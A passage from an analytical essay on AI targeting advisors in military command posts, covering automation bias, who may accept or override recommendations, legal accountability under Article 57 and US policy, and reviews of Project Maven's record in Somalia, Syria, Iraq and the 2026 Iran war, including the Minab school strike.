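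The screen could show the drone image, its age and the known gaps for a few seconds before it shows the advice. This gives the officer a chance to form an opinion before she anchors on the advisor's. *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation* tested a related idea with a tool for redirecting surveillance aircraft. The tool displayed mission factors along with its advice, so that operators could judge whether the software was using suitable data. As the title states, the extra context reduced the drawbacks of imperfect advice.

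Showing evidence for five seconds before each of 1,000 recommendations would take about 83 minutes of the cell's 20 hours, which seems acceptable. Five seconds matter much more to a crew with one minute to decide about a missile. The evidence must also be easy to read at that speed, or the crew may miss it, as the sailors on the Vincennes missed the altitude. Whoever chooses which picture appears first can still influence the answer, because people can anchor on a picture too.

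The software could hide its advice until the officer has entered her own answer, as in the West Point experiment, where cadets needed only seconds to make a first choice. A disagreement then shows her what to check. This works for simple questions such as "lorry or launcher?", but comparing 12 batteries by hand would take far too long, and that is the task she wanted the software for. She may also become attached to her own answer and reject good advice. Under fire, she could easily learn to enter anything just to make the recommendation appear. An army could require a first answer only for identifying the target, and let the software propose the gun straight away.

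A cap could limit the software to as many recommendations as the cell can check, which would be 240 an hour in the example. The cell would then have time to do its work, but the cap would not slow the enemy. An opponent who knew about it could send hundreds of cheap decoys to fill the queue before the real attack. In *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, Hart (2025) argues for going faster, because a war against a strong opponent would overwhelm NATO's present targeting. Hart, a retired British air vice-marshal who works for the software company Oracle, wants machine-speed processing and decision rights at the tactical edge.

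Hart's own target, however, is hundreds of strikes a day, and checking 300 strikes for five minutes each would take only 25 hours in total. A cap therefore need not reduce the number of strikes much if the software releases the useful recommendations first. The cap should have an exception for troops in immediate danger, and someone should record how often crews use the exception, because the cap won't protect anyone if every crew bypasses it.

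Parasuraman and colleagues (2009) tested target-recognition software that switches on only when needed. Participants supervised an unmanned aircraft and a ground vehicle while answering messages and watching a map for changes. They had six seconds to identify each target from the aircraft before it disappeared. The software was always off, always on, or on only when a participant began to miss changes on the map. Participants did better with the software than without it. They noticed the most changes and had the lowest workload when it came on only as needed.

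At a battery, the officer could make her own identifications on a quiet night to stay in practice, and get more help as the pace rose. But she would then rely on recommendations most when she had the least time to check them. Some critics also object that such systems are less predictable. An officer who doesn't notice that the help has switched off may take an empty screen to mean that nothing is there.

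**Slow review for grave cases.** The cell could approve a smoke screen in seconds and spend ten minutes on a strike next to a school. In the table, checking the 240 riskiest cases prevented twice as many errors as checking 240 at random. The cell needs simple criteria for choosing which cases to check, such as nearby buildings, a single source, a nearby border or a target type that the advisor often gets wrong. Each criterion adds cases to check. If a quarter of all strikes take place near buildings, a cell could spend all its checking time on them and still fall behind.

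The sorting fails if it relies on the same classification that needs checking. The Patriot software labelled the Tornado as a missile about to hit the battery, so a rule that gave urgent threats a fast review would have hurried the crew. The rule needs information from outside the classifier, which for an air-defence crew could be a list of friendly aircraft due back at the base. The list can be wrong or late, and an enemy may attack while those aircraft are returning, but a crew can check it in a few seconds.

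Sometimes the crew can also do something that makes waiting safer. A battery that fears an anti-radiation missile may be able to switch off its radar, which makes the battery harder for the missile to find but leaves it unable to track anything else. A patrol under fire may be able to move behind a wall, where a minute would be enough for the officer to check by radio whether the house opposite is occupied. An advisor could list such actions next to its recommendation, with the time each would gain.

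## Who may decide and who answers for the decision

An army should settle in advance who may accept the advisor's recommendations, who may override them and which cases must be referred to a higher headquarters. Otherwise, if moving a patrol behind a wall gains the duty officer a minute, she may spend it finding out whether the decision is hers or she must ask brigade, the headquarters above the battery.

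### Accepting, overriding and passing a case up

A battery's rules could fit on one card:

| Case | Who may order fire | Who may hold fire | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in open farmland, every constraint met | Duty officer | Duty officer | No fire |
| Nobody has checked the house next to the target | Duty officer, after another drone pass | Duty officer | No fire |
| Target within five kilometres of the border | Brigade | Duty officer or brigade | No fire |
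| Patrol under attack, link to brigade lost | Duty officer, within limits that brigade set beforehand | Duty officer | The request goes to the next battery |

These rules make it easier to stop a strike than to order one, which is suitable when the target is a parked truck and the strike can usually wait. They are much less suitable when a patrol is under attack, because refusing to fire can also lead to deaths. In that case, a refused request goes to another battery.

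The officer's freedom to override the advisor should depend on the reason for its advice. If the advisor recommends holding fire because a building is on the no-strike list, she shouldn't be able to fire, even if she is sure the list is out of date. She has to call whoever maintains it. But she should be free to disagree when the advisor recommends holding fire because it predicts an enemy trick, since nobody can show that such predictions are reliable.

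It is fairer to require officers to record a short reason whether they accept or reject the advice. Armies may be tempted to require a written reason only for rejections, but this makes accepting less work, and a tired officer will tend to accept. At 40 recommendations a day and 15 seconds each, recording every reason takes ten minutes a day, and in an emergency the officer can do it afterwards.

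The software should keep most of the record itself. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a draft US defence bill would require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection. For a neural network, the logic may be millions of numbers that nobody can interpret. Investigators would learn more from the inputs, the software version and the exact screen the officer saw, because they could then rerun the case with one input changed. A language model may answer differently when the case is rerun, so the record must also contain its original answer.

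The record should also include the limits in force at the time and any call from a superior. Otherwise, an investigator may blame an officer for a hasty decision even though brigade had told her to hurry.

### Mission command and the general at the screen

The same software can move authority down to the battery or up to a general. Without an advisor, the duty officer may have to call brigade to learn where the neighbouring unit is or whether a building is on the no-strike list. Once the advisor shows her this information, brigade has less reason to keep the decision. It can state its intent, set the limits and leave the rest to her, as mission command requires.

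But the link that brings information down to the battery also carries the drone picture up. A general 100 kilometres away can see the truck, the farmhouse and the recommendation, and can become the "tactical general" Johnson warned about by calling the battery to tell the officer what to do.

The general has a good reason to step in. Unlike the battery, he may know that diplomats are meeting the neighbour's government tonight. He will also have to explain the strike to political leaders if it goes wrong. For a target next to the border, his judgment may well be better than hers.

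A higher commander who decided on ordinary targets himself would soon run out of time. If 12 batteries each receive 40 recommendations a day and he spends five minutes on each recommendation, he needs 40 hours a day. He also sees only what reaches his screen, and may not hear the patrol leader's voice on the radio. If he intervenes often, officers will start waiting for his decision, and will have little practice in deciding alone when the enemy jams the link.

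A general can use his wider knowledge without directing individual guns. He can widen the border strip for the night or forbid fire near a town, and the advisor can apply the new limit at every battery. If he takes over a strike, the record should name him as the person who decided. Headquarters could delay the picture on his screen by a few minutes, which would make it difficult for him to interfere but would also stop him from preventing a mistake that only he could see.

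Authority can shift within a single command post as well. An article on The Cove describes a hypothetical commander of a battlegroup, a mixed force of roughly 600 to 1,200 soldiers, who has trained for years with a personal AI agent called "Niner+". The commander remains responsible for every decision, but will probably side with the agent over a young intelligence captain who arrived a few weeks ago. The article predicts that the commander and the agent will end up making the decisions, while the staff who might have caught an error lose their influence.

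The commander in the story can also be killed. His successor must then discard the agent or inherit it, and a successor who always defers to it effectively leaves the agent in command. This is an untested thought experiment, but it points to a problem that an army can plan for. An agent that has learned to restrain a rash commander may give poor advice to a cautious one. The successor could keep the agent's maps and data but drop what it learned about the dead commander. An intelligence officer who disagrees with the agent could also have a standing right to put her case to the commander before he decides.

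### One truck and two mistakes

The duty officer's screen reads: "Possible rocket launcher, seen by one camera four minutes ago, radar unavailable. In tests on farmland by day, 82 of 100 identifications like this were correct." She has two minutes to decide, and the drone could make another pass in 90 seconds. She orders the mortar section to fire without asking for the pass. The vehicle turns out to be a grain lorry, and the strike kills its driver and two people in a farmhouse.

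Now suppose she sees the same message but thinks the shape under the tarpaulin looks like a farm trailer. Again she doesn't ask for another pass, and this time she rejects the advice. The vehicle is a rocket launcher, and an hour later its rockets kill four soldiers at a bridge.

She had the same information both times and skipped the same check, so a fair inquiry would ask why she didn't use the 90 seconds. An inquiry that looked only at the deaths would judge her for something she couldn't have known.

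Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must also take feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. States generally understand "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances at the time.

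Courts consider the circumstances as they appeared to the commander. In 1948 a US tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic on a charge of needlessly laying waste to northern Norway. The judges considered the situation as he saw it at the time, when he wrongly believed that Soviet troops were about to pursue him.

By this standard the officer who hit the lorry probably fell short. Her screen showed an 18% chance of error, and she had time for another look. Her army could discipline her for carelessness, but carelessness doesn't make her a war criminal, because the crime of attacking civilians requires intent or, in some courts, recklessness. If a launcher had been raising its tubes to fire, another look might not have been feasible, and the same order could have been lawful even though the vehicle was a lorry.

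The officer who rejected the correct advice did not break Article 57, which doesn't oblige anyone to attack. Her superiors can still ask why she turned down a probable launcher without a second look.

The law is therefore stricter about following wrong advice than about rejecting right advice, but an inquiry may judge the rejection more harshly. The log contains the words "possible rocket launcher" in both cases, so the first officer's mistake looks understandable and the second officer's looks stubborn. Officers who notice this may decide that agreeing with the software is safer for their careers. An inquiry can reduce this pressure by also looking at the officer's other rejections. If 18 of every 100 such identifications are wrong, an officer who never rejects one will accept all 18 mistakes.

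### What falls on the developer, the tester and the superior

Suppose the screen had shown only "rocket launcher, 95%", although the developer's tests had found such identifications were right 82% of the time. The officer could not have known the figure was inflated, so much of the fault would lie with the developer, or with the tester who saw the results and approved the display. A tester would also have to answer for clearing the advisor for use in farmyards after trials only in open fields.

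Brigade's share of the responsibility depends on the tempo it set. If it had cut the officer's time limit to 30 seconds, she would not have had time for a 90-second drone pass. Brigade would have removed that check, perhaps for a good reason, such as rockets already landing. It should have to give that reason, and the record should name the person who shortened the limit.

Criminal law deals poorly with such chains of small decisions. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders answer for subordinates' crimes that they should have prevented or punished. The doctrine applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, and an honest mistake usually isn't one. Everyone in the chain may have been a little careless without anyone being guilty, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

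The state remains responsible for what its forces do, but victims may find it hard to hold the company that built the software liable. In 1992 a US appeals court dismissed a suit that relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 had brought against the government and companies involved in building the Aegis system. The United States later agreed to pay the families $61.8 million in a settlement with Iran, without admitting legal liability.

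An army that wants a developer to answer for an advisor has to say so in the contract. It could require the company to report known errors within a few days, give investigators access to the software and repair faults that units report. The tester could sign the limits of use, and the brigade commander could sign the time limits. Investigators of a fatal error would then know where to start.

### The Australian research on ethical choices

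If officers can blame the software for a bad strike, they may take less care to avoid one. Optimists expect the opposite, because an AI advisor could prevent a wrongful killing by pointing out that somebody is holding a camera. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested both expectations in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, with funding from the Australian Army's research scheme.

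In August and September 2024, 81 cadets and trainee officers from the Australian Defence Force Academy each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. They played gunners who controlled a weapon from a shelter 500 metres away to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. A stranger walked into view, and the gunner could click to shoot or let the clip run. The rules allowed fire only after positive identification of hostile intent.

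In one series of clips, the stranger carried a rifle or a camera and wore military or civilian clothes. In the other, a man or a woman carried a gun or a phone. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels like those of real object-detection software, and others had none. The researchers counted a choice as ethically correct if it followed the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict.

The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether they were right or wrong. But in the first series, the cadets were much less likely to choose correctly when the stranger carried a camera. Dobos and colleagues conclude that the participants relied mainly on their own eyes.

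More worryingly, the published figures suggest that in the sharper version of the first series, the cadets chose correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29% of the time when he had a camera. If so, they would have shot most of the people with cameras. These percentages are rough conversions of the article's model estimates, as it doesn't give raw counts, and they assume an ordinary logistic model, which the format of the estimates suggests. A correct label could have prevented many of these errors, but it apparently didn't help much.

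A correct label may have made a difference even though the measured difference was not significant. With the same model, the estimate is uncertain enough that a correct label could have raised the 29% to about 39% or lowered it to about 22%. In the sharper clips of the second series, the cadets chose correctly about 95% of the time, so even perfect labels could have improved their choices only slightly.

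The researchers had told the cadets that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. The cadets could also see the stranger, whereas an officer often has no direct view of the target. The labels only named objects, and a recommendation to shoot might have had more influence, as it did in Rovira's experiment.

The study therefore doesn't settle whether advisors make soldiers more or less ethical. It does give an army a reason to check whether users take any notice of a warning before counting that warning as a protection for civilians. The test also covered only choices that had a correct answer under the rules, not the harder case in which the rules allow an officer to fire and she has to decide whether she should.

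### Directive 3000.09 and the Political Declaration

Article 57 applies to an attack regardless of what software the officer used. Rules about the software itself are much less complete. The main US text is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the 2012 version defined an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official announcement, says that the 2023 update left the core of the directive unchanged.

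An advisor doesn't meet that definition, because a person decides whether to fire. It may still fall within the directive as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets that an operator has selected. Under the directive, such a weapon may, for example, point out possible targets to operators and rank the targets they have selected, which is close to an advisor's job.

Whether the directive applies then depends on whether the advisor is part of a weapon system. Software inside the battery's fire-control computer probably is, but a separate tablet that the officer reads before giving an order by radio probably isn't, even if it shows the same recommendation. Software like Maven, which can pass an approved order to the guns, falls in between. Even if the directive applies, semi-autonomous weapons generally don't need the senior-level approval that it requires for many autonomous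 ones.

President Trump ordered a rewrite of the 2023 text on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and called for yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so it is worth checking for a newer version before relying on the 2023 text. A commentary in Small Wars Journal suggested that the rewrite might relax the requirement for human judgment in non-lethal or lower-risk uses.

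In a sentence about civil liberties, free speech and privacy, the memorandum also states that commanders "shall remain responsible and accountable". This is not a general rule about AI in war. The memorandum's order for a separate policy on AI in national security systems matters more for advisors. These systems include military command-and-control software, so the policy could cover an advisor that Directive 3000.09 does not.

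The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers advisors more clearly, because it deals with military AI in general. It says that personnel who use such systems or approve their use should be trained well enough to understand what the systems can and can't do, make judgments that fit the context, and reduce the risk of automation bias. This includes the brigade's commander, who approves the use, as well as the duty officer. The declaration isn't legally binding, though, and it sets no standard for how much training is enough. Knowing that their labels could be wrong didn't teach the Australian cadets when to use the labels.

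### The defence authorization bills and the AI Guardrails Act

Congress sets much of US military policy through a yearly defence authorization act. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the act for fiscal year 2026 created a committee of senior officials to form policy on advanced AI and ordered a common framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces a separate provision on telling Congress about exceptions to the directive. None of these measures sets rules for when a duty officer may follow an AI advisor.

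The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal year 2027 goes further by requiring the Pentagon to make sure that people exercise appropriate levels of judgment and that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Liang lists the practical requirements, which include human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the system, and a store of reports on failures and near misses. The Senate draft would also have the Pentagon study whether AI erodes essential military skills. The House version leaves more of the details to the Pentagon.

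These provisions were not yet law in late November 2026. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the Senate failed to open debate on its own bill, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that committee staff were still negotiating a compromise after Thanksgiving. The bills expire if Congress doesn't finish before 3 January 2027.

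Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act on 17 March 2026. Her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026) describes it as a ban on firing autonomous weapons to kill without human authorization. The U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) is looser. It would prohibit autonomous weapons from using lethal force "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision", and the defense secretary could waive this for up to a year at a time. The bill would also prohibit the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons and restrict its use for monitoring or targeting people in the United States.

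The bill went to the Armed Services Committee. In NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, Slotkin said she expected it to become part of the authorization bill. The committee adopted a ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons, but Liang reports that the ban's text largely follows a different bill, by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand also introduced a bill in June. Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026) reports that it seeks a clear chain of human accountability for AI on the battlefield.

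Slotkin's act would have changed little for a battery's advisor on a foreign battlefield, since a human decides whether to fire. Under its waiver rule, though, the secretary would have to certify that a system is no more likely to produce a result contrary to the commander's intent than trained people doing equivalent work under equivalent conditions. An army could usefully hold an advisor to the same standard, but would first have to measure how often its own officers get such decisions wrong.

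### Whether an advisor needs a weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires parties to the protocol to determine whether using a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Lawyers disagree about whether such a review should cover software that only advises.

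Those in favour of treating the advisor as a weapon argue that it largely determines what the guns hit if officers accept nearly every recommendation. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole AI-supported kill chain as a weapon system, including the software that combines sensor reports and selects targets. A review of the software would then take place before the first strike, while Article 57 leaves the checking to officers who may have two minutes. Treating the chain as one system would also stop an army from avoiding scrutiny by putting the same software on a separate tablet.

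Opponents point out that an advisor doesn't fire anything, and that officers also choose targets with maps, binoculars and radios, which nobody reviews as weapons. A definition that included every program with some influence on an attack could cover weather forecasts and ammunition lists, and lawyers would have to review thousands of software updates. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) takes a more limited position and wants to update the directive's definitions instead of replacing them.

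The case for a weapons review is strongest when the software names or ranks targets, and weak when it only reports how many shells are left. A traditional review works well for poison gas, which is illegal wherever anyone uses it, but may not suit an advisor. The battery's advisor might be lawful on open farmland when officers have two minutes to decide, but dangerous in a town when they have thirty seconds. A useful review would therefore examine the written limits of use, the error rates behind them and the time officers will really have. Lawyers would review the advisor again whenever brigade changed any of these.

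## Reviewing how advisors have performed in war

After a battery has used its advisor in combat for a month, its army can check whether the limits that testers and lawyers set were right. Combat provides the real enemy and weather that every trial lacks, but the data are messy because armies don't plan strikes so that two groups of them can be compared.

### What to record and what to compare

A reviewer first has to know which strikes the advisor influenced. To investigate one strike, the reviewer may need only the inputs, the software version and what the officer saw on screen. A review of a whole month also requires records of cases that led to no strike, such as targets that officers rejected or that the advisor ranked too low for anyone to see, and of targets that people found without the advisor. For each case, the log should record whether the software detected the object, ranked it,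 chose the gun or summarised reports about it, and how long a person spent on the decision.

The log should also record the outcome, based on new evidence. If an analyst checks whether a destroyed vehicle was a launcher by looking again at the picture the detector labelled, she will probably repeat any mistake the detector made. A later drone pass or a visit to the site is a better check.

Comparing the months before and after an advisor arrives is easy but often misleading, because the war changes too. An army that can't equip all its batteries at once has a better option. It can choose at random which ones get the advisor first, and then calculate

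effect = (change in batteries with the advisor) − (change in batteries without it)

Suppose the share of strikes that harm civilians rises from 4% to 7% in batteries with the advisor and from 4% to 6% in batteries without it. A reviewer who only compared the rates before and after the advisor was introduced would attribute the whole three-point rise to it. But the rate also rose by two points in the batteries without it, perhaps because the fighting had moved into towns. Even with a fair comparison, a reviewer would need about 6,700 strikes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 4% and 5%.

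Armies and companies publish the number of targets their software has processed, which the software can count automatically, more often than the number that were correct. Suppose one advisor proposes 1,000 targets and 700 are right, while another proposes 300 and 285 are right. The first has processed more than three times as many targets, but it got 300 wrong, compared with 15 for the second. Staff can also raise the count by accepting weaker evidence.

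The count also doesn't measure military value. An enemy may fight on as before after losing 200 empty trucks, but losing two bridges might stop its attack. For a battery, the share of enemy launchers it hit before they moved would be more informative.

### Maven's first years

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 as a narrow experiment to help analysts who were searching drone video frame by frame. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, calls it arguably the US military's most significant AI project so far. Google was the first AI contractor. According to Newsmax, more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter of protest in 2018, and the company did not renew the contract. Palantir took over in 2024 according to Newsmax, but directly after Google's withdrawal according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026).

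Maven's early software detected objects, which is information automation. Palantir's Maven Smart System put the data feeds on one screen and added tools for acting on them. Maven had become an advisor as well as a detector by the time of a demonstration that Newsmax describes. In it, a Pentagon official turned an observed threat into a targeting task, and the system weighed the available forces and presented options.

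Even the reported date of its first use in war has changed recently. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (March 2026), by Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, placed the first major deployment after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when Ukrainian forces received a basic version. It reported mixed results there, because snow, dense foliage and decoys hindered the software. But a book published the same year by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson dates the software's introduction in Iraq, Syria and Somalia to December 2017. A review covering only the period since the 2022 invasion would therefore miss more than four years of strikes.

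Manson also reports that the first models had a detection accuracy below 30%, and sometimes below 10%, in new terrain with uncertain conditions. A reviewer would need to know what "accuracy" means here. If the software found only 30% of the vehicles, analysts who relied on it might have overlooked real threats. If only 30% of its alerts were correct, it pointed analysts at many harmless objects.

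### The Airwars figures for Somalia

Airwars and The Intercept jointly published Shabibi's analysis on 18 November 2026. It compares the two years before Maven reached Somalia with the two years after. According to Manson, US special forces had the software at Baledogle Airbase. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, and the last row of this table is derived from them.

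| | Two years before December 2017 | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for about 19.

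The change in the share of harmful strikes could be partly due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With those counts, a gap at least this large would appear roughly a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had not changed. The published shares are rounded, so the real counts might give a somewhat clearer result.

The rules had also changed. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". This removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Bot Mutiny gives two more possible causes from Shabibi's article: officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more.

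The looser rules applied for only the last nine months or so of the "before" period but for all of the "after" period. A reviewer could reduce this problem by comparing March to December 2017 with the same months of 2018. That would leave fewer strikes to count, and Maven would still be only one of several things that differed between the two periods.

Maven may also have added to the number of strikes, since one of its aims was to find more targets. Shabibi acknowledges that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. The Intercept's version of the article, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, states that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that, but they don't show that Maven increased harm,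 since it could have prevented some deaths in a campaign that was growing for other reasons.

Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that 91 to 167 civilians have died in the whole campaign since 2007, while US forces have confirmed five deaths. The minimum estimates for the four years in the table add up to 104, which is more than the minimum of 91 for the whole campaign, so the two Airwars totals probably follow different criteria, or Airwars has revised its records. The rule change may also have made the official count too low. Experts told The Intercept in 2020 that under relaxed standards the military may count more of the civilians it kills as combatants.

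Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's "superior technology" was critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war. Bot Mutiny's account of the reply contains no figures for Somalia. Bot Mutiny also says that the article includes no response from the Pentagon.

### A vehicle in Syria and a student in Iraq

Individual strikes can show more about how the software contributed to a decision. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Three hundred metres away, three men were driving home from work at an olive press. According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two of the men, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm and some use of his left hand.

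If this account is right, the detector correctly identified a vehicle, but people would still have had to work out whether the men in it were a threat. Maven's alert may still have mattered a great deal, because US forces had to find the vehicle before they could attack it. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, an entry in a register of AI incidents, classifies the evidence as press reporting only.

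In a later case, the military could not establish whether AI had played any part. On the night of 2–3 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on a US base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which directs US forces in the Middle East, said machine learning had helped identify the targets. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The Pentagon later acknowledged one civilian death from that night's strikes and sent al-Rawi's family a letter of condolence.

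A spokesperson told Airwars and The Independent that there was "no indication" of AI use in the targeting, but also that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. Both statements could be true if nobody recorded the software's role, though Airwars sees a contradiction. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US civilian harm assessments and reports that the assessments have not examined the technology behind the choice of target, so the absence of any mention of AI in one is not evidence of whether it was used.

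The death wouldn't necessarily mean the detector had erred, even if Maven had selected the car. The car may have been the intended target, with al-Rawi too close to it. In that case the failure was in checking who was nearby or in accepting the risk. Investigators could not tell which of these happened from a log that recorded only "AI used: yes".

Better labelling seems feasible. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of Maven, now puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products, according to Airwars. The notice would help a later investigator if it stayed attached when someone copied the product into a target file.

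### Operation Epic Fury

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the US called its part of the campaign Operation Epic Fury. The US campaign had more than 1,000 targets on its first day and settled to 300 to 500 a day by its third week, according to CSIS figures in Newsmax. On the 32nd day of the war, Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* gave the Trump administration's total as 11,000 targets, an average of about 340 a day.

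Kahn and colleagues, citing Manson, write that CENTCOM reportedly used Maven extensively and that senior commanders received information in minutes instead of hours or days. This claim about speed is the best-supported one about Maven's performance. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Newsmax how well Maven had worked. Newsmax assumes that Maven was central to the pace of the strikes, which is plausible, but the pace also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were in range and how many targets planners had listed before the war.

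Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, made a much larger claim in an interview that Democracy Now! replayed. He said that in the 2003 war against Iraq, 50 to 100 people took six months to plan for about 1,000 targets, and that this time one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks.

Taken literally, this means that each person did more than a thousand times as much work. A gain that large suggests the two jobs were different, or that much of the work happened elsewhere, for example when analysts prepared the data in advance. One person working on 2,000 targets for twelve hours a day would have had about five minutes for each. Sankar did not say how many of the targets were correct. He also said the software made US forces "50 times more productive than the adversary", but gave no figures for Iran.

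During the war, Maven also included a language model, Anthropic's Claude, which opened the system to many more people by letting them ask it questions in ordinary language. Claude could have saved an officer a search through several databases or given her a fluent summary of an outdated report. Neither Airwars nor Newsmax gives an example of a target that anyone added or removed because of Claude's answers, so its effect on the strikes is unknown.

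### The dispute with Anthropic and Maven's present status

Anthropic did not allow the military to use Claude for autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States. According to Airwars, tension with the Pentagon grew after reports that US forces had used Claude in their January 2026 raid on Venezuela. Anthropic refused to remove its safeguards, and in early March the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk". Reports suggested that US forces were still using Claude widely in the bombing of Iran.

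The two disputed limits do not obviously cover an AI advisor used abroad, because a model that summarises reports or suggests a target to someone who then approves the strike neither fires a weapon on its own nor monitors Americans. The dispute was therefore about what the Pentagon might do with Claude as well as what Maven was already doing.

By spring 2026 Claude's use in Maven was ending, and Newsmax reported that Google, xAI and OpenAI were possible replacements. Claude's results there would not necessarily apply to its successor, so anyone comparing strikes from March with strikes from October needs to know which model was running on each date.

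Maven has become more firmly established. According to Bot Mutiny, the deputy defense secretary told Pentagon leaders earlier in 2026 that Maven would become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the military's plans. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying in September that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" data systems. This removes some duplication but makes a later comparison harder, since fewer units will be working without Maven.

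### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that the strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iran says 168 children were killed. Newsmax cites media reports that the school's building had once belonged to a military complex.

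Preliminary findings in early March attributed the strike to "outdated" targeting information, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an internal Pentagon review and reported that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI had contributed to the strike. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a Russian-language account of Bloomberg's findings for the Ukrainian outlet Focus, names Maven as the AI system.

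The evidence for these factors is uneven. Both the preliminary findings and Bloomberg's account mention the old information. The claim about AI's role rests on officials' descriptions of a review that the Pentagon had not released by mid-October. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) puts AI in the headline, but the text lists it as one of several failures. Erfan writes that staff relied on an AI targeting system for work that had previously taken human analysts hours, and that deep cuts had weakened the office responsible for protecting civilians.

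"Over-reliance on AI" could describe quite different events:

| What may have happened | What would probably have prevented it |
|---|---|
| An old list named the building, and the software passed the entry on | A current list |
| Staff assumed that the software had checked the building's use | People assigned to check it |
| The software had recent evidence of a school and failed to show it | Better software or a clearer display |
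| The software proposed the building as a target by itself | A limit on what it may propose, and a check by a second source |

Several of these could have happened together. Old data would also have misled an analyst with a paper map, unless she had the time and habit of checking for newer images. People would still have been responsible in every row, because they chose the data, the staffing and the amount of checking. The building could not move, so any hurry must have come from the plan or the length of the target list. None of the published accounts shows which row is right, or whether Claude had any part in the decision.

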